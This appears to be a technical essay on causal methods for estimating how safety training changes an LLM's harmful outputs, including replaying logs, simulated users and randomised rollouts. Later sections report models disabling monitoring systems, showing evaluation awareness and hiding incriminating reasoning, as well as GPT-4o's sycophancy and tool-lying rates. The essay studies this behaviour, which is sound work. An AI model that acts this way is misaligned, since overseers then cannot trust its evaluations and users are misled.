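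Their examples use the same γ for both treatments, which would mislead an analyst of the worked example. A shared γ means that each group would have done worse with the other version than that version's own users did, or that each would have done better. The estimated effect then stays positive for every value of γ. But if the new version attracts riskier users, the old version would do worse with the new version's users than with its own, and the new version would do better with the old version's users. The analyst therefore needs two parameters with opposite signs. The estimated effect is zero if each shift changes the rate by a factor of 1.83, and in the example the factor is 3.66.

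Huang and McCartan (2025), in *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference*, extend robustness values to instruments and proxies, so that an analyst can compare the methods when none of their assumptions holds exactly. In their linear model, where the treatment has the same effect on everyone, a direct effect of the instrument on the outcome biases the estimate by that effect divided by the instrument's effect on uptake. If the offer directly raises harmful responses by 0.01 points, the error is 0.024 points when 42.4% of users accept, but 0.2 points when 5% do. When few users accept the offer, using it as an instrument can therefore give a worse estimate than ordinary adjustment.

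The three methods are also less independent than they look. A treatment proxy and an instrument must both satisfy the exclusion restriction, so either method is compromised if its variable directly affects the outcome. Hidden confounding of the outcome also makes other violations worse, including an instrument related to the hidden variable and an outcome proxy related to the treatment.

Huang and McCartan's main example is the effect of secret-police surveillance on individual protest in communist Poland. Their instrument is the number of local priests who secretly cooperated with the police. Adjustment for recorded variables gives an effect of −0.30 standard deviations, proxies give −0.63 and the instrument gives −0.81. All three estimates are negative, but the largest effect is nearly three times the smallest. In their model, an analyst who trusts the instrument must accept that the adjusted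 estimate is substantially confounded, and should be able to say what the confounder might be. Similarly, an analyst who uses a declined offer or proxies to estimate an effect from a deployment log should report the adjusted estimate beside that estimate and explain the gap.

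## Replaying logged contexts through both model versions

A developer has an advantage over most users of these methods because it can still run both versions of the model. Replay means running either version on logged contexts and grading the new responses.

The adjustment formula for the effect on the response combines P(m | t, x), the distribution of version t's responses to context x, with P(x), how often that context occurs. An analyst who has only a log must estimate both from it. A developer who can replay contexts needs the log only for the contexts, and can estimate P(m | t, x) by intervention, running each version on the logged contexts and sampling its responses.

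In replay, both versions answer every context, so overlap holds even if all traffic switched overnight or the new version has never served a user. The analyst needs no embeddings or weights, because the two versions receive the same text. Replay also removes the bias from deleted chats within each context. In the earlier deletion example, the logged harmful rates were 89% and 33%, but replaying the surviving requests gives the true rates of 80% and 20%, whatever users did with the original answers.

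The result still depends on whose contexts the developer replays. In the example with risky and ordinary requests, there are three natural choices.

| Contexts | Risky share | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version's traffic | 2.98% | 0.298% | 0.149% |
| New version's traffic | 10.90% | 1.090% | 0.545% |
| Both, pooled | 6.94% | 0.694% | 0.347% |

Replay can measure the new version's effect correctly and still forecast its live rate poorly. The new version halves the rate in every row. But if the developer replayed the old version's traffic before the release and used the result as a forecast, they would predict a rate of 0.149%. The live rate would be 0.545%, because the campaign brought in more adversarial users.

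### OpenAI's deployment simulations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested replay as a forecasting method on ChatGPT's GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 reasoning models. They drew user messages at random from the traffic of the model then in use, kept each conversation up to that message, and had the next model write the response. Automated graders labelled each response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the other nine were mostly deception, such as inventing a tool's output. After each release, the same graders labelled real responses.

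The data consisted of about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of the other models. The sample excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, enterprise, API and employee traffic, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the replay environment more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the live rates.

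Williams and colleagues compared replay with two simpler methods. One was OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" evaluation, which uses real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The other assumed each behaviour would stay as common as under the previous model.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Replay was good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. In 13 cases, the live rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six failures were on extremism, where every model scored an unsafe rate of 0.0%, so the evaluation predicted no change. Excluding extremism narrows replay's lead to nine correct predictions against seven, out of ten cases. Over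 all 27 cases, including those with small changes, replay was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

Predicting the rates themselves was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but even a crude method would produce a high correlation because some of these behaviours are hundreds of times as common as others. This selection of the GPT-5.4 forecasts shows how much accuracy varied.

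| Incidents per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast rate of this behaviour was 21 times too low. Compared with the live rate for GPT-5.2, the forecast implied that the behaviour would become six times rarer, but it became three times more common.

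Overall, replay did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. It scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average (p = 0.66). The score is a log-likelihood, in which errors about common behaviours tend to count most, and replay would have the better average if the fabricated facts category were excluded. Williams and colleagues had entered the GPT-5.2 rate for that category as 74 instead of 267.7. They found the mistake after seeing the outcomes, and correcting it changed the average from slightly favouring replay to slightly favouring the GPT-5.2 rates.

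Replay had a smaller error than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. This comparison favors replay, because in those categories a forecast of no change is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay had the smaller error in only 3 of the 9 categories whose rate changed less, and nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much.

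To avoid part of this error, a developer estimating the effect of a new version should replay the old version too, in the same environment, even though the old version's answers are already in the log. For harassment, the replayed rate was 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, a fall of 3%, while the live rate rose by 13%. Replay understated both levels by a third or more, but most of that error cancels when the two replayed rates are compared. Comparing the replayed rate for GPT-5.4 with the live rate for GPT-5.2 would instead suggest a fall of 35%.

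### Separating the environment from the change in prompts

A forecast can fail because the replay environment differs from the live product or because users send different things to the new model. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own live traffic once it had been released. Let r(new → old) be the rate when the new version answers contexts from the old version's traffic, and r(new → new) the rate when it answers contexts from its own. Then

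live rate / r(new → old) = [live rate / r(new → new)] × [r(new → new) / r(new → old)].

The first factor on the right compares the same model on contexts from the same source, so apart from sampling error only the environment differs. If this factor is far from 1, replay has not reproduced P(m | t, x), perhaps because the log omits an input, the sampling settings differ or a tool returns different output. The last factor compares the same model in the same environment on new and old contexts, so it isolates the change in prompts. The two factors can partly cancel each other.

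The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking error. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between their sampling pipeline and the one serving real users, and they have since fixed it.

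A developer can check the environment before a release by replaying the old version on its own traffic. Any gap between the replayed and live rates is a sign that the forecast may be off, but scaling the forecast by that gap does not reliably correct it. For GPT-5.4, scaling would have raised the harassment forecast from 36.5 to about 54, closer to the live rate of 63.4, but it would also have lowered the forecast for non-violent wrongdoing from 12.0 to about 8, further from the live rate of 11.4.

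A factor of 2.5 from the change in prompts may be tolerable in a forecast of rare events, but it is large compared with most effects of safety training. In the earlier invented example of users who disguise their requests, the new version's harmful-response rate is 0.22% on the old contexts and 0.52% on the new ones, a factor of 2.4. That was enough to shrink the fall in the rate from two thirds to one fifth. Replay also cannot separate the part of the factor that comes from users changing what they wrote from the part that comes from the users being different people.

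### How much rates vary without a new release

Williams and colleagues also tracked live rates from week to week. The median variation within one model's deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next. The change between models exceeded the variation within a deployment only among the largest changes, those above the 75th percentile.

A harmful-response rate therefore typically changes no more across a release than it does while the model name stays the same. An analyst comparing the month before a release with the month after needs to know how much the rate would differ between two months without a release, and should attribute only a clearly larger change to the release. Even a large change may have another cause, such as a campaign or a new system prompt.

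The weekly figures do not show what caused the variation. OpenAI changed system prompts and made other adjustments during each deployment, so some of the variation may come from the product rather than its users. Chance may also contribute. If the weekly rates come from the same samples as the forecasts, GPT-5 has fewer than 15,000 conversations a week, and its self-harm rate of 5.6 per 100,000 would produce about one incident among them. A developer could separate these causes by replaying one frozen version of the model on contexts from each week. Variation in the replayed rate, beyond sampling error, would come from the contexts, and any further variation in the live rate would come from changes to the system.

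Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent traffic, since it should resemble what the new model will receive. They had used traffic from longer periods, hoping to cover seasonal changes.

### Replay without access to private logs

Outsiders who can query both versions can replay public conversations instead. WildChat contains a million conversations that people agreed to share in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had each new model rewrite the last response in 100,000 of them. The resulting predictions of live rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private traffic. Predictions from WildChat correctly identified which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, which is better than chance but weak evidence about any single behaviour.

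Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and looked at where it failed. Prediction errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour tied to tools and long tasks as for the other categories. WildChat contains little tool use and few long tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

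OpenAI's graders read a model's private reasoning to judge, for example, whether the model knew a statement was false. Outsiders usually cannot see that reasoning. Hiding it raised the average error for misaligned conduct only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. Sheahan and Carroll also ran the models with OpenAI's full production safeguards. An outsider who queries a model through an API may be testing a different system, so an outsider's errors would probably be larger than these figures.

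### Tools and evaluation awareness

Replay becomes harder when a model acts through tools, because the files, websites and accounts it worked with have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes *mock replay*, which gives the new model the recorded tool outputs. This works as long as the new model makes the same tool calls as the old one. If it opens a different file, the log has no output to return.

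Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the missing outputs, using about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. The simulator had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and read-only versions of network services. A second model, acting as a judge, mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. Random guessing would give 50%. The researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge, so a different judge might identify simulated runs more often.

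*Shadow traffic* avoids outdated contexts. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that the company copies live requests to the new model and records its answers without showing them to users. The new model can then receive the same memory and search results as the old one, but the company still cannot let it send emails or edit files.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses replay to compare two models directly, and notes that the method avoids the confounding in real usage. GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each continued the same 54,218 internal coding tasks with simulated tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a fall of 53%. If we treat the two counts as independent, a 95% interval for the fall is about 30% to 69%.

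This comparison has no confounding by users, but the models may have behaved differently because they suspected a test. Astra's written reasoning showed such suspicion in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. This voiced suspicion is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Astra showed it in about 5,200 runs, and another 0.75% of those runs would have had to go seriously wrong to close the gap of 39 flags. That is more than five times Sol's overall rate. When OpenAI left out the tasks on which either model voiced suspicion, the fall was 57%.

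Unspoken suspicion is harder to rule out, particularly since the system card also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. Replayed conversations looked realistic in the earlier ChatGPT study, where GPT-5.2 judged 5.1% of them to be tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly 100% of conventional evaluations. A reply to the forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that tool errors and other surprises trigger suspicion in both real and replayed conversations. The problem may be worse with newer models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

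### Later turns, rare failures and missing users

Replay usually regenerates one response and keeps the old version's earlier answers fixed, so it can miss part of the training's effect. In the earlier two-turn example, 9.6% of the old version's conversations contain a disguised second request. Replaying the second turns would show harmful responses falling from 2.9% to 2.3% of conversations, because the new version handles disguised requests better. If the new version had answered both turns for the same users, it would have refused more first requests and provoked more retries, and the rate would have risen from 2.9% to 5.4%. Replay gives the correct direct effect here, but the total effect has the opposite sign.

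In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. The forecasts cover ordinary traffic, where retries after a refusal may be too rare to matter, so the result offers little reassurance about the people who try hardest to obtain harmful answers.

Replay is also limited when failures are rare. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and comparing two versions requires more data than detecting a behaviour. If the old version failed once in 200,000 messages and the training halved that rate, a million replayed contexts would yield about five failures from the old version and two or three from the new one, a difference that could easily be chance.

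Williams and colleagues propose replaying more of the contexts that are likely to cause failures and correcting the estimate for this oversampling. In the example with risky and ordinary requests, all harmful responses come from the 6.94% of requests that are risky. A developer who can recognise those requests could replay only them and multiply the result by 6.94%, which gives about the same precision with one fourteenth of the runs.

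Replay cannot supply contexts that the log lacks. OpenAI's sample contains nothing from people who opted out or used temporary chats. People with something to hide may be more likely to do either, and the effect of safety training on responses to their requests may be larger or smaller than in the sample. If the log omits the memory of earlier chats, both versions receive the same incomplete input. The comparison is then fair, but it measures the difference on inputs that no user's conversation produced.

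### Simulated users

Replay doesn't show how users would react to the new responses, so it cannot measure the effect on ratings or later behaviour, or follow a conversation past the new answer. Some developers therefore use a language model to play the user. They give it a short persona, such as a 30-year-old man, let it talk to each version and compare the results. This looks like a randomised experiment with identical users in both arms.

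*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that simulated users do not stay the same across arms. A short persona leaves most traits open, and the language model fills them in from whatever it reads next, including the answer it is supposed to be judging. If one health coach speaks technically and another in general terms, the same simulated man may be a serious athlete in the first conversation and inactive in the second. Let L be the traits in the persona, V all other traits and A the arm. The simulation averages outcomes over P(V | A, L), whereas a real experiment averages over P(V | L). This is the difference between observing and intervening, and it arises because the model learned from text in which people's traits influenced what happened to them.

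The researchers tested for this drift with negative controls. After each conversation, they asked the simulated user about matters the conversation could not have changed, such as race, citizenship and political party. In one experiment, the simulated user asked for a book or film recommendation, and the assistant praised a title in one arm and criticized it in the other. In another, a leading statement preceded a survey question. In both experiments, answers to the control questions differed substantially between arms for most of the models tested.

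Adding traits to the persona often reduced the drift, but the choice of traits mattered. In the survey experiment, adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased the drift for several models, while adding answers to questions closely related to the topic reduced it. In the conversations, one model, GPT-OSS-20B, hardly improved. As Lin and colleagues added traits, the estimated effects changed at first and then levelled off, which suggests drift had distorted the initial estimates. They had no real users for comparison, so the size of the remaining bias is unknown.

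Refusals could easily cause such drift. In the two-turn example, half of users are determined, and 50% of all users retry after a refusal. Suppose a simulator treats a refusal as evidence that the user is the kind of person who makes forbidden requests, and so plays a determined user 80% of the time. The simulated retry rate would then be 68%, and the estimated rise in harmful second responses would be 5.3 percentage points instead of the true 3.9, even though both versions of the model responded exactly as they would in deployment.

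If users cannot tell which version they have, a developer can check the simulator against its own log. The two-turn formula identifies how often users would retry after a given answer to a given request, averaged over the users of both versions. In the example this rate is 50%, so a simulated rate of 68% would reveal the drift. The raw logged rates, 32% for the old version and 68% for the new one, would be the wrong benchmark because the simulator would match the new version's rate exactly despite the drift.

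## Randomised rollouts, and how log-based estimates compare with them

Replay and simulated users both leave out how real people react to a new version. A developer can observe those reactions without confounding by running a randomised rollout, often called an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users receive the new version and the others keep the old one.

In the graph, chance is then the only cause of T, so no two-headed arrow touches T. For every later variable, including the user's messages, the responses and the downstream outcome,

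P(y | do(t)) = P(y | t).

The analyst can compare the two groups directly, even if users react to the version's name (T → Y) or write different prompts for it (T → X). In an ordinary log, these reactions prevent identification because T also shares hidden causes with Y and X, but randomisation removes those shared causes.

### What a rollout measures that replay does not

The difference between the groups, or arms, is the total effect of the version. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) calls this an induced-distribution comparison and contrasts it with a benchmark's common-distribution comparison. If the two comparisons have opposite signs, a company that deploys the better-scoring model would choose a different model depending on which comparison it used. In the earlier two-turn example, replaying second turns favours the new version, but a rollout would show harmful second responses rising by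 3.9 percentage points.

A developer can combine the two methods to find out how much of the total effect comes from users adapting. Randomisation gives both arms the same mix of people, apart from chance, so any other difference between their contexts is an effect of the version. In the invented example of disguised requests, the direct effect is −0.43 points and the total effect is −0.13, so adaptation adds 0.30. Without randomisation, the 0.30 might instead come from the two versions having different users.

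The unit a company randomises determines how much user adaptation a rollout captures. If it randomises the version for each message, most conversations contain text from both versions, and nobody experiences either one for long. Randomising whole conversations captures retries after a refusal, but users still carry habits from one version to the other. Randomly assigning each user to one version for several weeks also captures what users learn over time.

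The analyst should compare users by the version they were randomly assigned, including those who switched back. Dropping these users would restore the confounding, since users who switch may differ from those who stay. The choice of denominator also matters, because the new version may change how many messages people send. Suppose ordinary users send a tenth fewer messages to the new version, and the number of harmful responses stays the same. The harmful rate per message then rises by about 11%, while the rate per assigned user does not change.

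### How many conversations a rollout needs

Suppose the old version gives 30 harmful responses per 100,000 turns and the company wants to detect a fall to 15. With harmful-response probabilities p₀ and p₁, an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level requires about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

independent turns in each arm, which comes to 157,000.

| Harmful responses per 100,000 turns | Turns needed per arm | Expected harmful responses, old and new |
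|---|---|---|
| 300 → 150 | 15,700 | 47 and 24 |
| 30 → 15 | 157,000 | 47 and 24 |
| 3 → 1.5 | 1.57 million | 47 and 24 |
| 30 → 27 | 4.97 million | 1,490 and 1,340 |

For rare behaviour, the precision of the comparison depends almost entirely on the number of incidents. Detecting a 50% reduction takes about 70 incidents across both arms combined, and detecting a 10% reduction takes about 2,800.

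These figures assume that turns are independent, but harmful requests tend to come from the same people. If each user in an arm contributes m turns, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two turns by the same user, the variance of the arm's estimated rate is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Suppose 1% of users account for all the harmful responses, at a rate of 3% of their turns with the old version and 1.5% with the new one. The averages are again 30 and 15 per 100,000. The company needs about 231,000 turns per arm if each user contributes 20 turns, and about 542,000 if each contributes 100. The correlation ρ is only 0.03 in the old arm and half that in the new one, so even a small correlation can more than triple the required sample. Recruiting more users therefore helps more than following the same users for longer.

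Most companies with a popular chatbot have enough traffic for live tests, but the tests have other drawbacks. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026), which concerns user engagement with a conversational product, notes that each experiment uses up traffic, takes several days to produce results and competes with other experiments for a limited number of slots. Any harm the new version does during a test affects real people.

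Someone must also grade hundreds of thousands of responses. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) compares two ways of measuring how common a category of content is in each arm of a production experiment. In the reference method, a language model labels a sample from every arm. The cheaper method uses the scores of an existing classifier, calibrated against such labels. In a test of stronger content filtering on a recommendation service, the cheaper estimates all fell within the reference method's 95% confidence intervals. But filtering changes which items people see, whereas safety training changes how the model writes, so a classifier calibrated on the old version's answers may misjudge the new version's. A company should therefore check the calibration separately in each arm.

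### Spillover between the arms

Even in a randomised rollout, one user's outcome can depend on which version other users have. When it does, the effect the rollout measures can differ from the effect of releasing the new version to everyone.

Jailbreaks are an obvious channel. When only 1% of users have the new version, few people look for ways around its refusals, and those who find one have few others to share it with. In the example of disguised requests, suppose traffic shifts half as far in such a small rollout as it would after a full release. Openly harmful requests then fall to 1.75% of the new arm's traffic, and disguised ones rise to 1.25%. The new version's harmful-response rate is 0.37%, so the rollout shows a fall of 0.28 percentage points, compared with only 0.13 after the full release.

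People can also end up in both arms. A user whose request the new version refuses may open a second account and happen to get the old version. This adds harmful responses to the old arm and makes the training look more effective than it is. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) explains that advertising experiments have this problem when they identify people by browser cookies, because one person may use several browsers and devices. Facebook largely avoids it by requiring a login, but a chatbot that people can use without an account lacks that protection.

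To reduce spillover, a company can assign whole organisations or countries to one version, but the clusters are then much larger, so the rollout needs far more data. It can also give the new version to 10% of users in some countries and 90% in others, choosing the countries at random. If the measured effect depends on the share, users are affecting one another.

### When the rollout measures the wrong outcome

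A rollout can correctly estimate an update's effect on the measured outcome and still miss a harm which that outcome does not capture. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

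Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users. It compared the models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, and patterns of use. The users who tried the update seemed to like it, and offline evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no deployment evaluation measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th it had seen enough to change the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

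The test probably measured a real preference for the new model, and nothing in this account suggests that the randomisation failed. But the update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the model's training rewards, so OpenAI judged the model partly by the kind of feedback it had trained the model to earn. A model that learns to please raters will get good ratings whether or not it serves them well, and a larger test would only have measured its popularity more precisely.

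Another weakness was the short time horizon. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. For example, someone may enjoy an answer that encourages a rash decision, then regret the decision a month later.

A grader that scored sycophancy in both arms could have detected the change, since randomisation identifies the effect on any recorded outcome. For safety training, this means choosing the harmful behaviours before the test starts and measuring them directly, along with refusals of harmless requests. OpenAI has since said it will treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase for users who want to give direct feedback.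 These volunteers may notice problems that a metric misses, but they choose to take part, so comparing them with other users would be an observational study.

### Combining a log, a small experiment and replay

Live tests are costly, so a company may have only a few hundred randomised outcomes but millions of logged ones. Jin and Syrgkanis study how to combine a large confounded log, a small experiment and a simulator that replays models on stored contexts.

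Their theorem separates writing a response from judging it. Let r(x, m) be the average outcome in the experiment when the context is x and the response is m, whichever model wrote it. The average outcome of version t in context x is then

E[Y | do(t), x] = Σₘ p_sim(m | x, t) r(x, m),

where p_sim is the simulator's distribution of responses. Averaging over contexts gives the overall value of version t. The theorem relies on five assumptions.

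| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A1, randomisation | In the experiment, the version is unrelated to the hidden user state, overall and within each context | Users change their prompts to suit the version |
| A2, valid simulator | Replay produces responses with the same probabilities as the live service, and only responses that can occur in the experiment | Replay lacks the user's memory or tools |
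| A3, stable outcomes | The same context, response and user state lead to the same distribution of outcomes in the log, the experiment and a release | Users react to the version's name |
| A4, no hidden influence on the response | The user affects the response only through the context | The recorded context omits earlier turns |
| A5, matching contexts | The experiment has the same mix of contexts as the population of interest | The experiment excludes business customers |

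The proof uses A1 and A4 to show that users who receive a given response to a given context in the experiment have the same mix of hidden states as everyone with that context. Their average outcome is therefore what it would be if everyone with that context received that response. A3 implies that this average also holds in a release, A2 gives the probability of each response, and A5 justifies the final averaging over contexts.

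Randomising the version does not guarantee the second half of A1. Suppose all kinds of users disguise their requests with the new version, but only determined users do so with the old one. Then, within the context "disguised request", the old arm contains only determined users and the new arm contains a mixture, even though the assignment was random. So the theorem applies most naturally to opening messages from people who do not yet know which version they have. It leaves out the effect of users adapting, which a direct comparison of the arms includes.

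Under A1, the experiment alone identifies the value of each version it includes, although Jin and Syrgkanis write that identification requires both the simulator and the experiment. The value is the average outcome in that version's arm, or the average within one context for a value specific to that context. The simulator makes the estimate more precise, because outcomes from every arm help to estimate r. It can also extend the method to a model that was not in the experiment, if the tested models could have written that model's responses.

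The theorem does not use the log. Jin and Syrgkanis use it afterwards to reduce estimation error, and compare six ways of estimating r. The next table shows how well each method picked the best of 20 summarisation systems for each news article. Summaries are scored from 0 to 1, and regret is the best available score minus the chosen summary's score. The last column gives the average percentage by which a method's regret exceeded that of the best method in the same setting.

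| Method | Use of the log | Use of the experiment | Average rank in 48 settings | Excess regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVCI | Pooled with the experiment | Sets the weight of the log | 2.04 | 4.8% |
| OBS-Only | Fits the whole model | None | 2.83 | 7.9% |
| EXP-Only | None | Fits the whole model | 2.90 | 8.8% |
| Grounded | Provides a first prediction | Corrects the prediction | 3.21 | 7.9% |
| CVCI-Residual | Provides a first prediction and helps fit the correction | Helps fit the correction and sets the log's weight | 4.40 | 24.0% |
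| Representation-EXP | Supplies a compact summary of each context and response | Fits a model on that summary | 5.62 | 77.6% |

The log helped most when randomised outcomes were very scarce. With 2,000 logged outcomes and 20 randomised ones, CVCI had a regret of 0.0128, compared with 0.0170 for EXP-Only, which uses only the randomised outcomes. With 200 randomised outcomes, EXP-Only reached 0.0121, slightly better than any method that used the log. These differences are fragile. EXP-Only ignores the log, yet with 20 randomised outcomes its regret was 0.0170 in the runs with the smaller log and 0.0140 in the runs with the larger one, a difference about 70% as large as CVCI's advantage.

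Estimating a model's average value is also a different task from choosing the best model for each article, and it is closer to what a company wants to know about safety training. Representation-EXP, which ranked last at choosing models, was the most accurate of the four methods at estimating average value. With 20,000 logged outcomes and between 100 and 800 randomised ones, its typical error was 0.020, compared with 0.048 for OBS-Only and CVCI and 0.084 for EXP-Only. Adding a doubly robust correction reduced the average error of OBS-Only to 0.039 but nearly doubled that of EXP-Only, because a correction based on so few randomised outcomes is noisy.

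In a second benchmark, on software patches, the ranking of methods depended on what the score measured. Representation-EXP was among the best when the score mostly reflected features its summary captured, such as a patch's size. Methods that used logged outcomes did better when the score depended mainly on whether the patch fixed the bug. A summary of responses built from ratings or text length is likely to have the same problem if the outcome of interest is harm.

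Both benchmarks use real model outputs, but Jin and Syrgkanis simulated the log and the experiment by resampling stored outputs under rules they chose. The results therefore compare estimators under known confounding and do not measure how confounded a real deployment log is.

### Is an experiment necessary?

In Jin and Syrgkanis's graph, the front-door formula recovers the function r from the log if there is enough overlap. This is the same function that they take from the experiment, so their statement that identification is impossible without randomisation is too strong for this graph.

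An experiment requires less overlap than a log-based estimate. For a given context, the log must contain each response from every version that users choose, because the formula averages over all those versions. In an experiment, each response need only occur under at least one version, because the users in every arm are alike.

To see the difference, suppose that in the earlier example of a single dangerous request, the old version always complies and the new one always refuses. As before, 80% of the old version's users are casual and 80% of the new version's are determined.

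| Users who later attempt harm | Old version, always complies | New version, always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| In the log | 42% | 42% |
| In a randomised rollout | 60% | 30% |

In the log, the training appears to have made no difference. The front-door formula cannot correct this, because the old version never refused and the new version always did. A randomised rollout gives each version an even mix of users, so comparing the two versions gives the true effect, a fall of 30 percentage points.

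Most real logs are close to this extreme because the answers are free text. Even an experiment seldom contains the same answer twice, so the analyst needs a model that predicts outcomes for similar texts. In an experiment, that model can learn from all arms together, whereas a front-door estimate needs predictions of how each version's users would react to answers that only the other version writes. Jin and Syrgkanis's statement is a reasonable description of what usually works with long answers. If responses are short or standardised and users cannot tell the versions apart, a log may be enough.

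### What happened when researchers checked adjustment against experiments

Researchers in other fields have tested observational methods on data for which a randomised experiment provides the right answer. The best-known test is Robert LaLonde's from 1986, which Imbens and Xu (2024) describe and repeat with modern tools in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*.

LaLonde used an American programme that gave people with very poor job prospects up to a year of training. The programme had chosen about half of its applicants at random, and for the men in his sample the experiment showed that training raised later earnings by $886 a year. He then replaced the randomised control group with men from two national surveys, the CPS and the PSID. In the year before the programme, the CPS men had earned $14,000 on average and the PSID men $19,000, compared with $3,000 for the trainees.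 After adjusting for recorded differences, he often estimated large negative effects, and the estimates varied widely between methods. Tests of how well each model fitted the data did little to identify the better estimates.

In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a more hopeful conclusion. They matched a subset of the men, for whom two years of earlier earnings were available, to survey respondents with a similar estimated probability of being in the programme. Their estimates came close to $1,794, the experimental benchmark for that subset.

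Imbens and Xu applied ten methods to the same subset, including doubly robust estimators and machine learning. They also trimmed the samples, keeping only people with close counterparts in the other group. Trimming changes the population, so each trimmed sample has its own experimental benchmark.

| | CPS, full | CPS, trimmed | PSID, full | PSID, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental benchmark | $1,794 | $1,911 | $1,794 | $306 |
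| Unadjusted difference | −$8,497 | $1,483 | −$15,204 | −$1,505 |
| Adjusted estimates | All positive, several near the benchmark | All centred on the benchmark | $4 to $2,420 | All negative |
| Apparent effect on earnings before the programme | Large and negative | Negative | Large and negative | Negative |

Once the groups overlapped, the choice of method mattered much less, but the methods could still agree and be wrong. With the trimmed PSID sample, all the estimates had the wrong sign, although they were too imprecise to rule out the benchmark.

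The last row of the table is a placebo test, which uses earnings from before the programme as a negative control. The apparent effects on those earnings come from differences between the groups that the adjustment missed. The test failed even for the CPS sample, where the main estimates looked excellent, so an analyst without the experiment would have had good reason to distrust an answer that happened to be right. Effects on particular kinds of people were even harder to recover, with estimates ranging from −$5,667 to $7,102 in the full CPS sample, compared with −$236 to $3,817 in the experiment.

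As an example of data that pass the placebo tests, Imbens and Xu reanalyse a survey of Massachusetts lottery players, used to estimate how the size of a prize affects later earnings. The survey recorded six years of earnings before the win, and the tests found no sign of hidden differences. No separate experiment confirmed the estimate, but the adjustment was more credible because chance largely determined who won how much, and because the earlier earnings measured the same thing as the outcome. The closest equivalent to those earnings in a deployment log would be several months of each user's behaviour before the new version arrived.

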